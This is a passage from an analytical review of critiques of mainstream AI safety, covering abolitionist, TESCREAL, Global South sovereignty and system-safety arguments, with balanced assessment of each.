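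Chen expects "safe AI" to do the same to people who object to how AI companies make money. For example, packers in a warehouse that tracks their every movement may want the tracking to stop. In the name of safety, they instead get an auditor who checks whether the software scores Black and white packers equally accurately. If it does, the company keeps the software and receives a certificate.

The history supports a warning more than a prediction, because a phrase from the 1940s can be only a small part of the cause of the rise in American imprisonment. The steep rise began in the 1970s, about 25 years after Truman's promise, and drug laws and rising crime also contributed. Audits don't always protect the systems they examine. Auditors found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and in June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition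 software, under pressure from the protests over George Floyd's murder as well as the auditors' evidence. The danger Chen describes is greatest where people can ask for nothing more than an audit. He accepts that AI should be safe, and he credits the people who strengthen privacy and reduce bias.

Abolitionists have a practical way to tell the two situations apart. Critical Resistance, an American organisation that campaigns against prisons and policing, judges a proposed police reform partly by whether it reduces police funding and officers' technology. Paying to correct bias in a police face-recognition system does neither, while cancelling the contract does both. Funders of AI research could similarly ask whether a project, if it succeeds, will give the institution that caused the harm more power or less.

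### What abolitionists build instead

People who want to close prisons need other ways to keep people safe. In restorative justice, a facilitator brings together someone who caused harm and the person they hurt to work out how to repair the harm. Transformative justice also addresses the conditions that led to the harm, such as poverty or racism. In *AI for Abolition?*, Carolyn Wang, Avriel Epps and colleagues (2025) set out to design an AI system for facilitators and began by asking them what a good one would do.

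The team interviewed nine practitioners from across the United States with nearly 100 years of combined experience. Seven were people of colour, four of them Black. Six then joined a "dreaming session", where small groups received a fictional conflict to mediate and imagined technology that might help. Most of their requests were modest, such as help with agendas, emails and teaching materials, and statistics to show funders. Some also wanted software that could analyse a session and give the facilitator feedback. None of the uses on the final list put the AI in direct contact with the people in conflict.

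The team distilled six principles from the interviews, such as "Violence creates more violence", and turned them into twelve questions about a model's answer. These include whether the answer acknowledges unequal power between the people involved, whether it encourages the facilitator to notice their own bias, and whether it recognises when the courts or a university office would make things worse and helps explore alternatives. The team plans to give typical tasks to several models, ten times each. Annotators will choose between pairs of answers, rate each answer against the questions on a five-point scale and mark the passages that justify the rating. The team wants the simplest model that meets the practitioners' needs, because the groups it serves have little money.

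The 2025 paper reports no results from models, so it cannot show whether existing systems fail these tests. It does show how an evaluation changes when outsiders write it. Developers also compare paired answers in RLHF, but here practitioners decide what counts as a good answer. The practitioners still have no authority over the companies that train the models.

Their standards also need testing. On one of the twelve questions, a model loses points for phrases like "need to" and "should", which can sound coercive. But a facilitator arranging a meeting between a violent man and his former partner may need to be told that he must not learn her address. The annotators' overall preferences might correct for such a case. There is also a risk that software meant to keep people out of prison could help imprison them. If it transcribes a session in which someone admits to an assault, prosecutors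 could demand the transcript unless the law protects it.

### Community safety on the road

Advocates of AI regulation often point to cars, which became safer after governments required seatbelts and better design. In *Rethinking AI Safety*, Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025) offer a different history of the road through the Pan-American Highway system, La Virgen del Carmen (the patron saint of transport workers) and the Green Book (a guide for Black motorists). They use these cases to argue that safety is something people feel and practise, and that it depends on social and political conditions as well as on the machine. They also argue that when measures built into the system fall short, the people living with the danger know best what tools they need.

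The Green Book is the clearest of the three. Victor Green, a Black postal worker in Harlem, began publishing it in 1936. It listed hotels, restaurants and garages that would serve Black travellers, at a time when a Black driver who stopped in the wrong town after dark could be attacked. A stronger seatbelt would not have prevented such attacks, and engineers could not have discovered the danger by testing the car. An equivalent for AI might be a list, kept by tenants, of landlords whose screening software rejects people with housing vouchers.

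Community knowledge has limits as a model of safety. Green looked forward to the day when nobody would need his guide, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought that day closer by banning discrimination in hotels and restaurants. His guide helped readers avoid dangerous hotels, but making those hotels admit them took a law. Residents also learn about dangers from experience, which helps with a landlord's software but much less with a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

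The history of car safety further complicates the critics' case. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) returns to Ralph Nader, who argued in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* that American carmakers were selling dangerous vehicles. The industry had promoted safety through education and enforcement, which were meant to improve drivers, and "engineering", which meant the design of roads. Carmakers controlled none of these. Nader insisted on looking at the vehicle as people actually used it and called for stronger government intervention. Congress passed a law on vehicle safety standards in 1966. American road deaths per mile driven have since fallen by more than three-quarters, though better roads and medical care also helped.

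*Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that AI safety should concentrate on present harms in the systems where people use the models. But in Nader's example, it was the carmakers who told people to look beyond the product. An AI company could likewise blame a harmful result on careless users or a badly run hospital. The example therefore supports studying a model in use only if its developer stays responsible for the parts it controls. Community-based safety needs the same condition, or tenants will be left to maintain their own warning list while the software company changes nothing.

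### The charge of eugenic ancestry

Silva and Oduro say that AI safety's neglect of anti-Blackness is no accident. They support this claim with *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), which traces the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies AI's social harms. Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement the paper criticises, working largely on AI safety.

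TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping outlooks. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope posthuman minds will spread through space, and singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence within decades. Rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live far in the future.

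Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Early twentieth-century eugenicists ranked races and classes by supposed intelligence, and more than 30 American states passed sterilisation laws. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of thinkers who hoped to produce superior beings through genetic engineering and computing instead of selective breeding. Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the first wave remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

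In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres also argues that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions, but not why anyone founded the leading AI companies. Torres says Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had been involved in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind, and that they acted on its belief that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres thinks that without these ideologies almost nobody would be discussing AGI today.

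The part about the founders is plausible, but the last step goes too far. The researchers who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s already hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence in a machine, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, decades before effective altruism existed. Whatever the founders' original motives, revenue now gives companies a reason to continue.

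### What an idea's origins can prove

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation and regression. Researchers now use these methods to expose racial discrimination, and nobody could refute their results by pointing to Galton. Huxley's politics likewise have no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Testing the model can settle that question.

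The origin of a belief matters more when the belief has no independent support. People can reasonably ignore a prediction that a bridge will collapse if it is based only on a dream, but not after an engineer finds a crack. Some claims in AI safety now have independent evidence. Others rest heavily on judgement, such as how to weigh trillions of possible future people against those alive today, so it is reasonable to ask who made the judgement and what they assumed.

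The concept of intelligence may carry an inherited assumption into AI research. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers, took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics, which also asserted that average IQ differed between racial groups. The link is troubling, but the definition itself concerned reasoning, planning and learning, and the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could write code and solve problems. They could have dropped the citation without changing any result. To show that the definition's origin still causes harm, critics would need to find a test or a funding decision that depends on ranking people.

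The evidence of racism among individuals includes an email from the 1990s in which Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism, wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email in 2023. Critics can fairly hold it against him and ask how his colleagues responded, but one man's email cannot show that such attitudes are widespread among today's AI developers. Showing that would require surveys of developers, or evidence about whom they hire and how they treat those employees.

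The best-argued published reply is Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, which is mostly about the bundle rather than eugenics. Brennan grants that the acronym helps outsiders see what Silicon Valley takes for granted. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will decide humanity's future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven outlooks as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, which published a guide to the paper, gives the critics' likely answer that the claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to AGI, and that not everyone associated with them shares every view. That answer protects the argument about the companies' founders, but it also makes it harder to conclude anything about a particular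 safety researcher from the acronym.

Torres warns that longtermists could justify almost any sacrifice for the sake of a future paradise. Brennan replies that longtermists rarely act on their strangest thought experiments, and that large effective altruist funders also pay for work that helps people now. Some of Torres's opponents partly agree with the criticism. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier short book, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer longtermists such as Toby Ord avoid them. A commenter on the same forum, discussing *Conspiracy theories, left futurism, and the attack on TESCREAL*, complains that Gebru and Torres sometimes say false or misleading things. But the commenter also calls it a problem if the best moral theories would justify atrocities in imagined cases and unacceptable risks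 in real ones.

Brennan believes the real dispute is about facts. On this view, people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't expect this worry about climate change instead. Brennan's quotations from Torres suggest otherwise. Torres has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies continue to develop at their current rate, and supports a moratorium on AI research. The two sides therefore share more of the fear than their quarrel suggests, but they disagree about whether a superintelligence would be worth having even if someone could make it safe.

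Gebru and Torres propose that researchers give up AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols. This proposal does not depend on the history of eugenics. Doctors can check a program that looks for eye disease against known cases, but nobody can list everything that a general assistant ought to do. Still, a defined task does not guarantee safety. The algorithm that denied extra care to Black patients in American hospitals had a defined task. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that their software for designing medicines had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours after they told it to seek out toxicity.

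## The case for sovereignty and self-determination

Many Global Majority authors treat dependence on foreign AI as a safety risk in itself, because even a program with one well-defined task can put a country at risk if nobody there can inspect it, change it or keep it running. They propose sovereignty as the remedy, meaning the ability of a state, people or community to control the technology and data it depends on. A government, an Indigenous people and a single citizen may all claim control over the same data, so it matters whose sovereignty an author means.

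### Dependence as a safety risk

Segun and colleagues sort the risks of AI in Africa under the same three headings as the *International AI Safety Report*. Under malicious use they list altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. Under malfunctions they include Meta's content moderation. Its software wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020, yet Meta failed to catch hate speech and violent content during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The systemic risks include the loss of outsourced office work, worth about $200 million to Ghana's economy, and the discarded hardware at the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra.

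Segun and colleagues also list dependence on American and Chinese technology companies as a concern. Huawei planned to invest $430 million in African data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion programme for Kenya. The researchers worry that such suppliers could give foreign governments access to African data. They cite a 2020 accusation, which China denied, that it had used cameras from Huawei to eavesdrop on the African Union's headquarters.

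Segun and colleagues classify this dependence as malicious use, which fits awkwardly because a cloud contract harms nobody by itself. Dependence is better understood as a weakness that makes other failures harder to prevent or repair. It has little to do with the fraud in Ghana, since a criminal can clone a voice with software from any country. It matters much more for the moderation failures. Ethiopians could complain to Meta, but they could not retrain its software or make it hire more people who read Tigrinya. Researchers who define AI safety narrowly worry about systems that nobody can correct or switch off. Meta could correct or switch off its systems in Ethiopia, but the people in danger had no way to do so.

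Segun and colleagues define sovereignty as Africa's ability to control its own technology infrastructure and digital ecosystem, and so be self-reliant. They base the demand on history, arguing that colonial states and now "neo-colonial tech giants" have systematically undermined the sovereignty of African peoples. Complete self-reliance is out of reach even for rich countries, though. American companies need Taiwanese factories to make their best chips, and those factories need Dutch machines. But the United States has many ways to put pressure on Taiwan and the Netherlands, while Malawi has little leverage over its suppliers. Reducing this one-sided dependence is a more realistic goal than complete self-reliance.

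Authors from other regions make similar arguments. The Brookings Institution commissioned a series on AI safety from writers on Africa, Southeast Asia, Oceania, the Caribbean and Latin America. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), which introduces it, warns that governments increasingly buy AI developed in the West while relying on large companies' computers. It adds that China's growing AI exports also need more transparency. In the series, Craig Ramlal wants Caribbean countries to produce AI themselves instead of passively providing data. Okolo reports that Anguilla earned $32 million in 2023 because technology companies wanted web addresses ending in ".ai", the island's country code. This income gave Anguilla no say over what those companies built.

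### From ownership to control

Less than 1% of the world's supercomputers are in Africa, according to a figure that Segun and colleagues cite. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, reports that non-African companies own most of the continent's submarine cables, fibre-optic networks and data centres. Much sensitive data about African populations is stored abroad, for example in Ireland.

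The countries and companies that own the infrastructure or control the biggest markets tend to write the rules. The London think tank Chatham House expects that African states may follow the European Union's AI Act to keep access to European customers, as some already follow European rules on cyber governance. Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, explains this pattern through coloniality. Much of international law took shape while European empires ruled the countries now subject to it. Countries that industrialised early also hold many of the patents and dominate the bodies that set technical standards, so latecomers pay licence fees and adapt to others' choices.

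Chatham House calls the European approach paternalistic. The better complaint is that Ugandans cannot amend the AI Act where it suits them badly. Foreign rules can still be good for the people who live under them, and a Ugandan might welcome the Act's ban on social scoring regardless of who wrote it.

Suppliers and their governments can also withdraw access. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) reports that African countries fell into a tier with limited access. In May the Trump administration, which preferred to deal with countries one by one, announced that it would rescind the rule. Both decisions changed the prospects of any African university that wanted to buy chips, but African governments had no vote in either.

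In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and messaging for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not adopted the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. This was ordinary office software, but a hospital that relied on a foreign AI model could lose access in the same way.

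There is also evidence that dependence limits people's power to inspect AI. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who designed twelve African evaluation projects and who controlled their computers, data, funding and access to models. Africans led the design of eight, but only two teams also controlled the resources: Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African team behind SAfriSenti, a test of how well models detect sentiment in African languages. Only these two reached high independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this result is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their stronger finding is that no project documented access to the internal workings of a proprietary model, or to any model before its release, so the projects' results came too late to affect the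 decision to release.

Kenya's part in a July 2025 test of AI agents illustrates what Png calls the paradox of participation, in which people are included while others keep the resources and set the agenda. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models. The automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were well placed to spot its mistakes, but they did not control the scoring tool. Canada, a rich country, had no documented role in running models either, so neither poverty nor colonial history fully explains the division of work.

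Local control of hardware does not always make a country safer. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let government data move to foreign clouds, where Russian missiles could not reach it. Foreign hosting strengthened Ukraine's sovereignty because the suppliers supported Ukraine and the government chose to use them, a choice that governments unable to change suppliers do not have.

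### Whose sovereignty?

Segun and colleagues define sovereignty as something Africa has, but their conclusion refers to the sovereignty of African peoples. The difference matters because governments are usually the ones who act for "Africa". Evans (2026) finds in *AI Geopolitics and the Strategic Bargaining Position of the Global South* that AI sovereignty has moved from political rhetoric to working policy. Governments can pass data laws, buy computers and require companies to store data within the country. Senegal has moved government data to domestic servers, but a Chinese company built the national data centre it opened in 2021. Chatham House says such policies can be "performative" and may strengthen foreign interests.

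Indigenous peoples make a separate claim, often against the state they live in. Png describes the Indigenous data sovereignty movement as seeking control over data from and about Indigenous communities and their lands. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, the people whom the data describes should benefit from its use and decide how others use it. Researchers should answer to them and judge possible harms by their values. CARE complements the older FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet the FAIR principles even if the community it came from never agreed to share it.

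In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, held a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and recorded some 300 hours of speech in about ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that could transcribe its archive of interviews with elders. It turned down companies that wanted the data, because it did not want them to sell the language back to people whose grandparents had been beaten at school for speaking it. Under its licence, which draws on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the data for the people it came from and allows uses that benefit them.

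Māori people chose the purpose of Te Hiku's work, held the data and set the terms, so the project did more than add a language to someone else's product. But a licence doesn't restrain developers who can get speech data without permission. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model it released in 2022, on web audio that included Māori speech, and Te Hiku had no say in it.

Individuals also claim control over data about themselves. Privacy laws let them refuse consent, correct mistakes and sometimes challenge automated decisions. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws but say enforcement is often weak.

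These claims can conflict. The national digital identity database that Kenya's government set up served the state's sovereignty, but the country's Nubians needed protection from the state. They descend from Sudanese soldiers whom the British army brought to Kenya, and they have long struggled to get identity papers. They feared that a system built on those papers would shut them out of public services. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission sued, arguing that the system violated the rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. In 2020 the High Court stopped the government from collecting DNA and location data and told it to put proper legal safeguards in place before going ahead with the database.

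A state can also give away control that an Indigenous people claims. New Zealand joined a Pacific trade agreement that limits its members' power to restrict cross-border data flows. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the government had failed to protect Māori interests when it accepted those rules.

A community can also disagree with its members. Suppose a Māori speaker wants to sell recordings of her voice to an American company. Under ordinary privacy law, her consent is enough. The company then needs only a few hundred willing speakers to build a product in everyone's language, even if the rest object. Requiring the community's consent too would prevent this, but it would also let community leaders veto what she does with her own voice, so she would need a way to appeal.

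### What campaigners asked for in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Three days earlier, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 civil society organisations, and the Alliance is a network of 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. CIPESA (2026), an African digital-policy organisation in the Alliance, published the statement's full text. The two coalitions argue that AI has consolidated the "neocolonial structures of development" and that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

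| Demand | Main measures | Who would gain control |
|---|---|---|
| End AI "extractivism" | Precaution before deployment; a global minimum standard for dignified work | Workers and the public, if governments enforce it |
| Share responsibility according to power | International funding for locally led AI in the South | States and local developers |
| End corporate impunity | A moratorium on AI that poses a high risk to human rights; a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations | Individuals, against companies and states |
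| Fair data governance | "Development sovereignty" over data that crosses borders; community stewardship; personal data protection | States, communities and individuals |
| Public compute | A "CERN for AI", with a central hub and a network of research centres | Researchers in developing countries |

The principle of shared but unequal responsibility comes from climate treaties, which place greater obligations on the rich countries that caused most of the damage. The last demand is modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments jointly pay for machines that few could afford alone. A shared facility would reduce the companies' control, but its users would depend on whoever ran the central hub, so they would need seats on its board as well as computing time.

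The demand on data shows how hard it is to satisfy everyone who claims sovereignty. The coalitions want states, communities and individuals all to have a say, but give no rule for when the three disagree. They also do not define "development sovereignty", so a government could invoke it to keep health records in the country for local researchers, or to override patients who do not want researchers to have them.

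In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, stresses development more than corporate wrongdoing. It warns that its members could become dependent on foreign AI trained on their own national data. For example, a health ministry could supply the patient records that improve a diagnostic model and then pay to use the model.

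The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose any of these measures. By the end of July, five civil society coalitions, including the Forum and the Alliance, had published the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) with recommendations for improving later Dialogues.

### Bargaining with demand and minerals

Countries that cannot win these changes at the United Nations might be able to bargain for them. Mohamed and colleagues quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted in 2017 that most developing countries would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied more of their AI software, China or the United States, and would become economically dependent on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, observes that companies and governments often treat the Global South as a market rather than as an equal partner. Countries in the South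 could use this position to get better terms by bargaining together, because customers can threaten to buy elsewhere. Segun and colleagues want a permanent forum of the African Union's 55 members to negotiate with technology companies for fair terms and stronger security.

Suppose ten governments each bring a cloud company $20 million a year in profit, and they want the right to inspect its models. Inspections would cost the company $150 million a year. A government that threatens to leave on its own puts only $20 million at risk, so the company refuses. If all ten threaten to leave together, the company could lose $200 million and should agree. But it can also offer five of them a discount of $5 million a year each. If the other five then leave, it loses $100 million in profit and $25 million in discounts, which is still less than the inspections would cost. Each government therefore has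 a reason to take a private deal before the others do.

The same problem affects minerals. *Collective Bargaining in International Economic Law* (Camarillo, 2026) argues that countries that negotiate alone face pressure to accept a larger economy's terms, and that regional groups can resist that pressure. But *Fragmented Leverage*, a newsletter article by cafradar, finds that African governments call for collective bargaining and then prefer to sign separate agreements.

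The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, showed in 2025 that a mineral producer can have power. It suspended cobalt exports in February and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so the policy hurt makers of phones and electric cars far more than AI laboratories. Chinese companies also own many of the mines and refine most of the metal. In December, Congo signed a minerals partnership with the United States. Producers can therefore use their minerals to bargain for money and local refineries more effectively than for a right to inspect AI models. Even a good deal for the Congolese government might give nothing to the people who live beside the mines.

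### When governments use the language of sovereignty

The main objection to this approach is that a government can use sovereignty to protect its power over its own people. Segun and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Ugandan police said that facial-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear that the government will use the cameras against its opponents. Activists in Zimbabwe worry about similar cameras in Bulawayo. Moving the servers to Kampala or Harare would not help these activists, and it could make matters worse because the police would no longer need a foreign company's cooperation. Likewise, if Ethiopia's government had controlled Meta's moderation while it was fighting in Tigray, it could have silenced Tigrayans.

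Powerful states also use anti-colonial language against their rivals. In a column for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, an institute director at Fudan University in Shanghai warns of "digital colonialism 3.0", blames a small number of Western countries and recommends China's own AI initiatives. He does not mention Huawei's data centres in Africa. Similarly, *How Western Big Tech Drives Digital Colonization Through AI Tools* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, accuses Palantir, Apple, Microsoft and Google but no Chinese or Russian company. The two coalitions in Geneva, by contrast, named both American and Chinese corporations, and Segun and colleagues discuss the risks from both countries. The state outlets' selective use of the argument does not make it wrong, but readers can reasonably distrust anyone who accuses only a rival's companies of colonialism.

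Defenders of sovereignty reply that it must rest on human rights. Segun and colleagues put a rights-based approach first in their plan for Africa, and Chatham House wants an international human rights framework to protect diversity in AI. The coalitions' proposed moratorium covers both the sale and use of remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it would bind the Ugandan police as well as Huawei. A government that demands control over foreign companies but rejects such limits on itself is asking for power over its citizens, even if it invokes colonialism to justify the demand.

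This reply is convincing where someone can enforce the rights. Kenya's High Court enforced them in the identity case. In 2021 Nigeria suspended Twitter after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and the following year West Africa's regional court ruled the suspension unlawful. Africans brought both cases and African judges decided them, so no foreign government had to intervene. Where judges answer to the president, a promise to respect rights gives little protection. A journalist in such a country may be safer with her email on a server in Ireland, even though nobody in her country controls it.

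## The case that companies and a small community define safety too narrowly

The complaint that too few people control AI does not depend on a theory of colonialism. Some philosophers, social scientists and engineers take the dangers of advanced AI seriously but object to how AI companies and a close-knit community of researchers and donors define the problem. These groups usually define safety as a property of the model that technical experts can measure and improve. The critics say this leaves out the institutions that build, sell and use the model, even though those institutions often determine whether anyone gets hurt.

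### Questions that better training cannot answer

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, made this argument in the journal *Science* in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from systems already in use. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda behind this work could not answer critical questions, and called for a sociotechnical one.

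The critics' concern applies even to a model that always does exactly what its operator intends. A government could buy such a model and have it read every citizen's messages to find people who are planning protests. Everyone else should fear the model because it is perfectly aligned with the government. Better training cannot settle whether the government should have the model or who could make the government stop. Safety researchers count serious misuse within their field, but this government would not call its own surveillance misuse.

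The argument also applies to catastrophic risks. A test may show that a model is close to a dangerous capability, but executives decide whether to release it, with investors and competitors in mind. Research on the model alone will not explain their decision.

Lazar and Nelson go further and claim that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers. They are right if that approach includes the technical work, because even a regulator with full power to block dangerous models needs a test that identifies them.

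### How a community's beliefs reached governments

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues try to explain the technical agenda's influence. They describe the agenda's supporters as an epistemic community, a network of experts whose recognised competence gives them authority with policymakers (*Activism by the AI Community*, 2020). Ahmed and colleagues add that members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

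They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how AI will shape the future. She then takes a job building language models, and in her spare time she uses the same forums to read papers about making the models safer. One community has supplied her friends, career plan and reading, without anyone giving her orders.

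Forecasts, research papers and prizes turn the community's beliefs into something a government can use. A forecast gives a vague worry a date or a probability. A research paper turns it into a technical problem that a laboratory can work on. A prize attracts outsiders and directs them to the questions its funder considers important. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The fund was willing to pay its critics, but it chose the question, so an essay on automated welfare decisions could not have won.

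The fund closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November, but other donors remained. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from inside the network. People also move between these organisations and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When politicians wanted advice about advanced AI in 2023, the community already had people and proposals to offer.

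### What companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present AI safety to the public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results from each. These 75 documents were 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which studies how a text's wording makes someone's authority seem natural and what its writers leave out. Two of them developed a list of labels, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Metaphors", and tested it on small batches. One then applied it to the whole collection.

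They found that the companies spread responsibility for future safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who must answer for harm that has already happened. Google warned users not to trust AI more than it deserved, and advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also presented themselves as the right people to manage the danger. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with the technology's effects on society, and it put its own chief executive on its safety committee. Anthropic compared its evaluations to the monitoring of nuclear power stations and the flight testing of new aircraft, but wanted regulation to be "surgical". In most countries an outside regulator can shut down a nuclear plant, so the nuclear comparison implies that regulators should have similar power over AI companies.

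Some of these findings follow from the method, since researchers who search for "responsibility" and "accountability" will find documents about them. De and colleagues also had no comparison group, so they cannot show that AI companies avoid blame more than drug companies or ministries do. Two of the most revealing documents, OpenAI's 2018 charter and Google's 2019 paper on governance, predate both companies' chatbots.

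Google wrote that leaving some highly consequential decisions to companies would be undemocratic. De and colleagues argue that by treating these decisions as exceptions, Google strengthened its claim to govern everything else. They may be right, but if a company's statements count as evidence that it claims authority even when they disclaim it, no company document could count against the theory.

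METR's work provides a more direct check on OpenAI's claim about the cutting edge. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models but does not build any. Its work suggests that evaluators need access to advanced models but do not need to own them, although the companies still decide who gets access.

### Why safety engineers look at the whole system

Engineers in older industries learned from accidents to look beyond individual components. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus landed in heavy rain in Warsaw. Its software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust or raising the spoilers, wing panels that help slow a plane, until sensors showed that the plane was on the ground. This rule was sensible because using them in the air could cause a crash. But the pilots had prepared for a crosswind that was no longer blowing as reported, so the plane touched down on one side first,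 and its wheels skimmed over the water on the runway. About nine seconds passed before the software registered the landing. The plane ran off the runway into an earth bank, and two people died.

The software had worked as its designers specified, so testing it against that specification would not have revealed the danger. The accident resulted from the combination of the software's rule, the outdated wind report, the water and the bank. An engineer who studied the whole landing could have prevented the deaths by changing the rule, speeding up the wind reports or removing the bank.

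System safety is the discipline that studies hazards in this way. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology used it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) to criticise the first full *International AI Safety Report*, about a week after its publication. The report defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe answers that this describes reliability, which a component can have by itself. Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, he argues that reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. An accurate face-recognition system can reliably help a government persecute a minority. Aviation weather models make mistakes, but flights remain safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

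How people define safety affects where they look for remedies. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities saw the broken levee as the hazard, so they afterwards built a $14.5 billion flood control system. The essay argues that neglected public services and other failing infrastructure also contributed to the deaths. It recommends starting with a harm and tracing everything that produces it, instead of starting with a model's capability and guessing what might follow. For example, developers who started with capabilities built filters against forbidden content, but users then had very long conversations with chatbots, which made the models' safety training less effective.

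Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can specify all the settings in which people will use such a system. For safety-critical work, he would often prefer a simpler model or no AI. This is good advice for a hospital, which can write procedures, train its staff and decline to buy a system. It helps less against a criminal who uses a model to design a weapon, because he will not follow safety procedures. In that case, the developer may be the only one able to prevent the harm, by limiting what the model can do or who can use it. Dobbe is also too strict when he says that nobody can make any claim about safety without knowing the context. A model that cannot design a pathogen cannot do so in any laboratory, although testers must check that extra training or better tools would not give it the ability.

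Another difficulty with looking at the whole system is that if everyone contributes to a harm, a company can say that responsibility is shared. De and colleagues criticise this language. Dobbe argues that once a malfunction is foreseeable, those who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing it and should not leave this to ordinary users. A good system analysis therefore ends with a list of who must change what, because without one, companies can use the analysis to blame someone else.

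### One word for several projects

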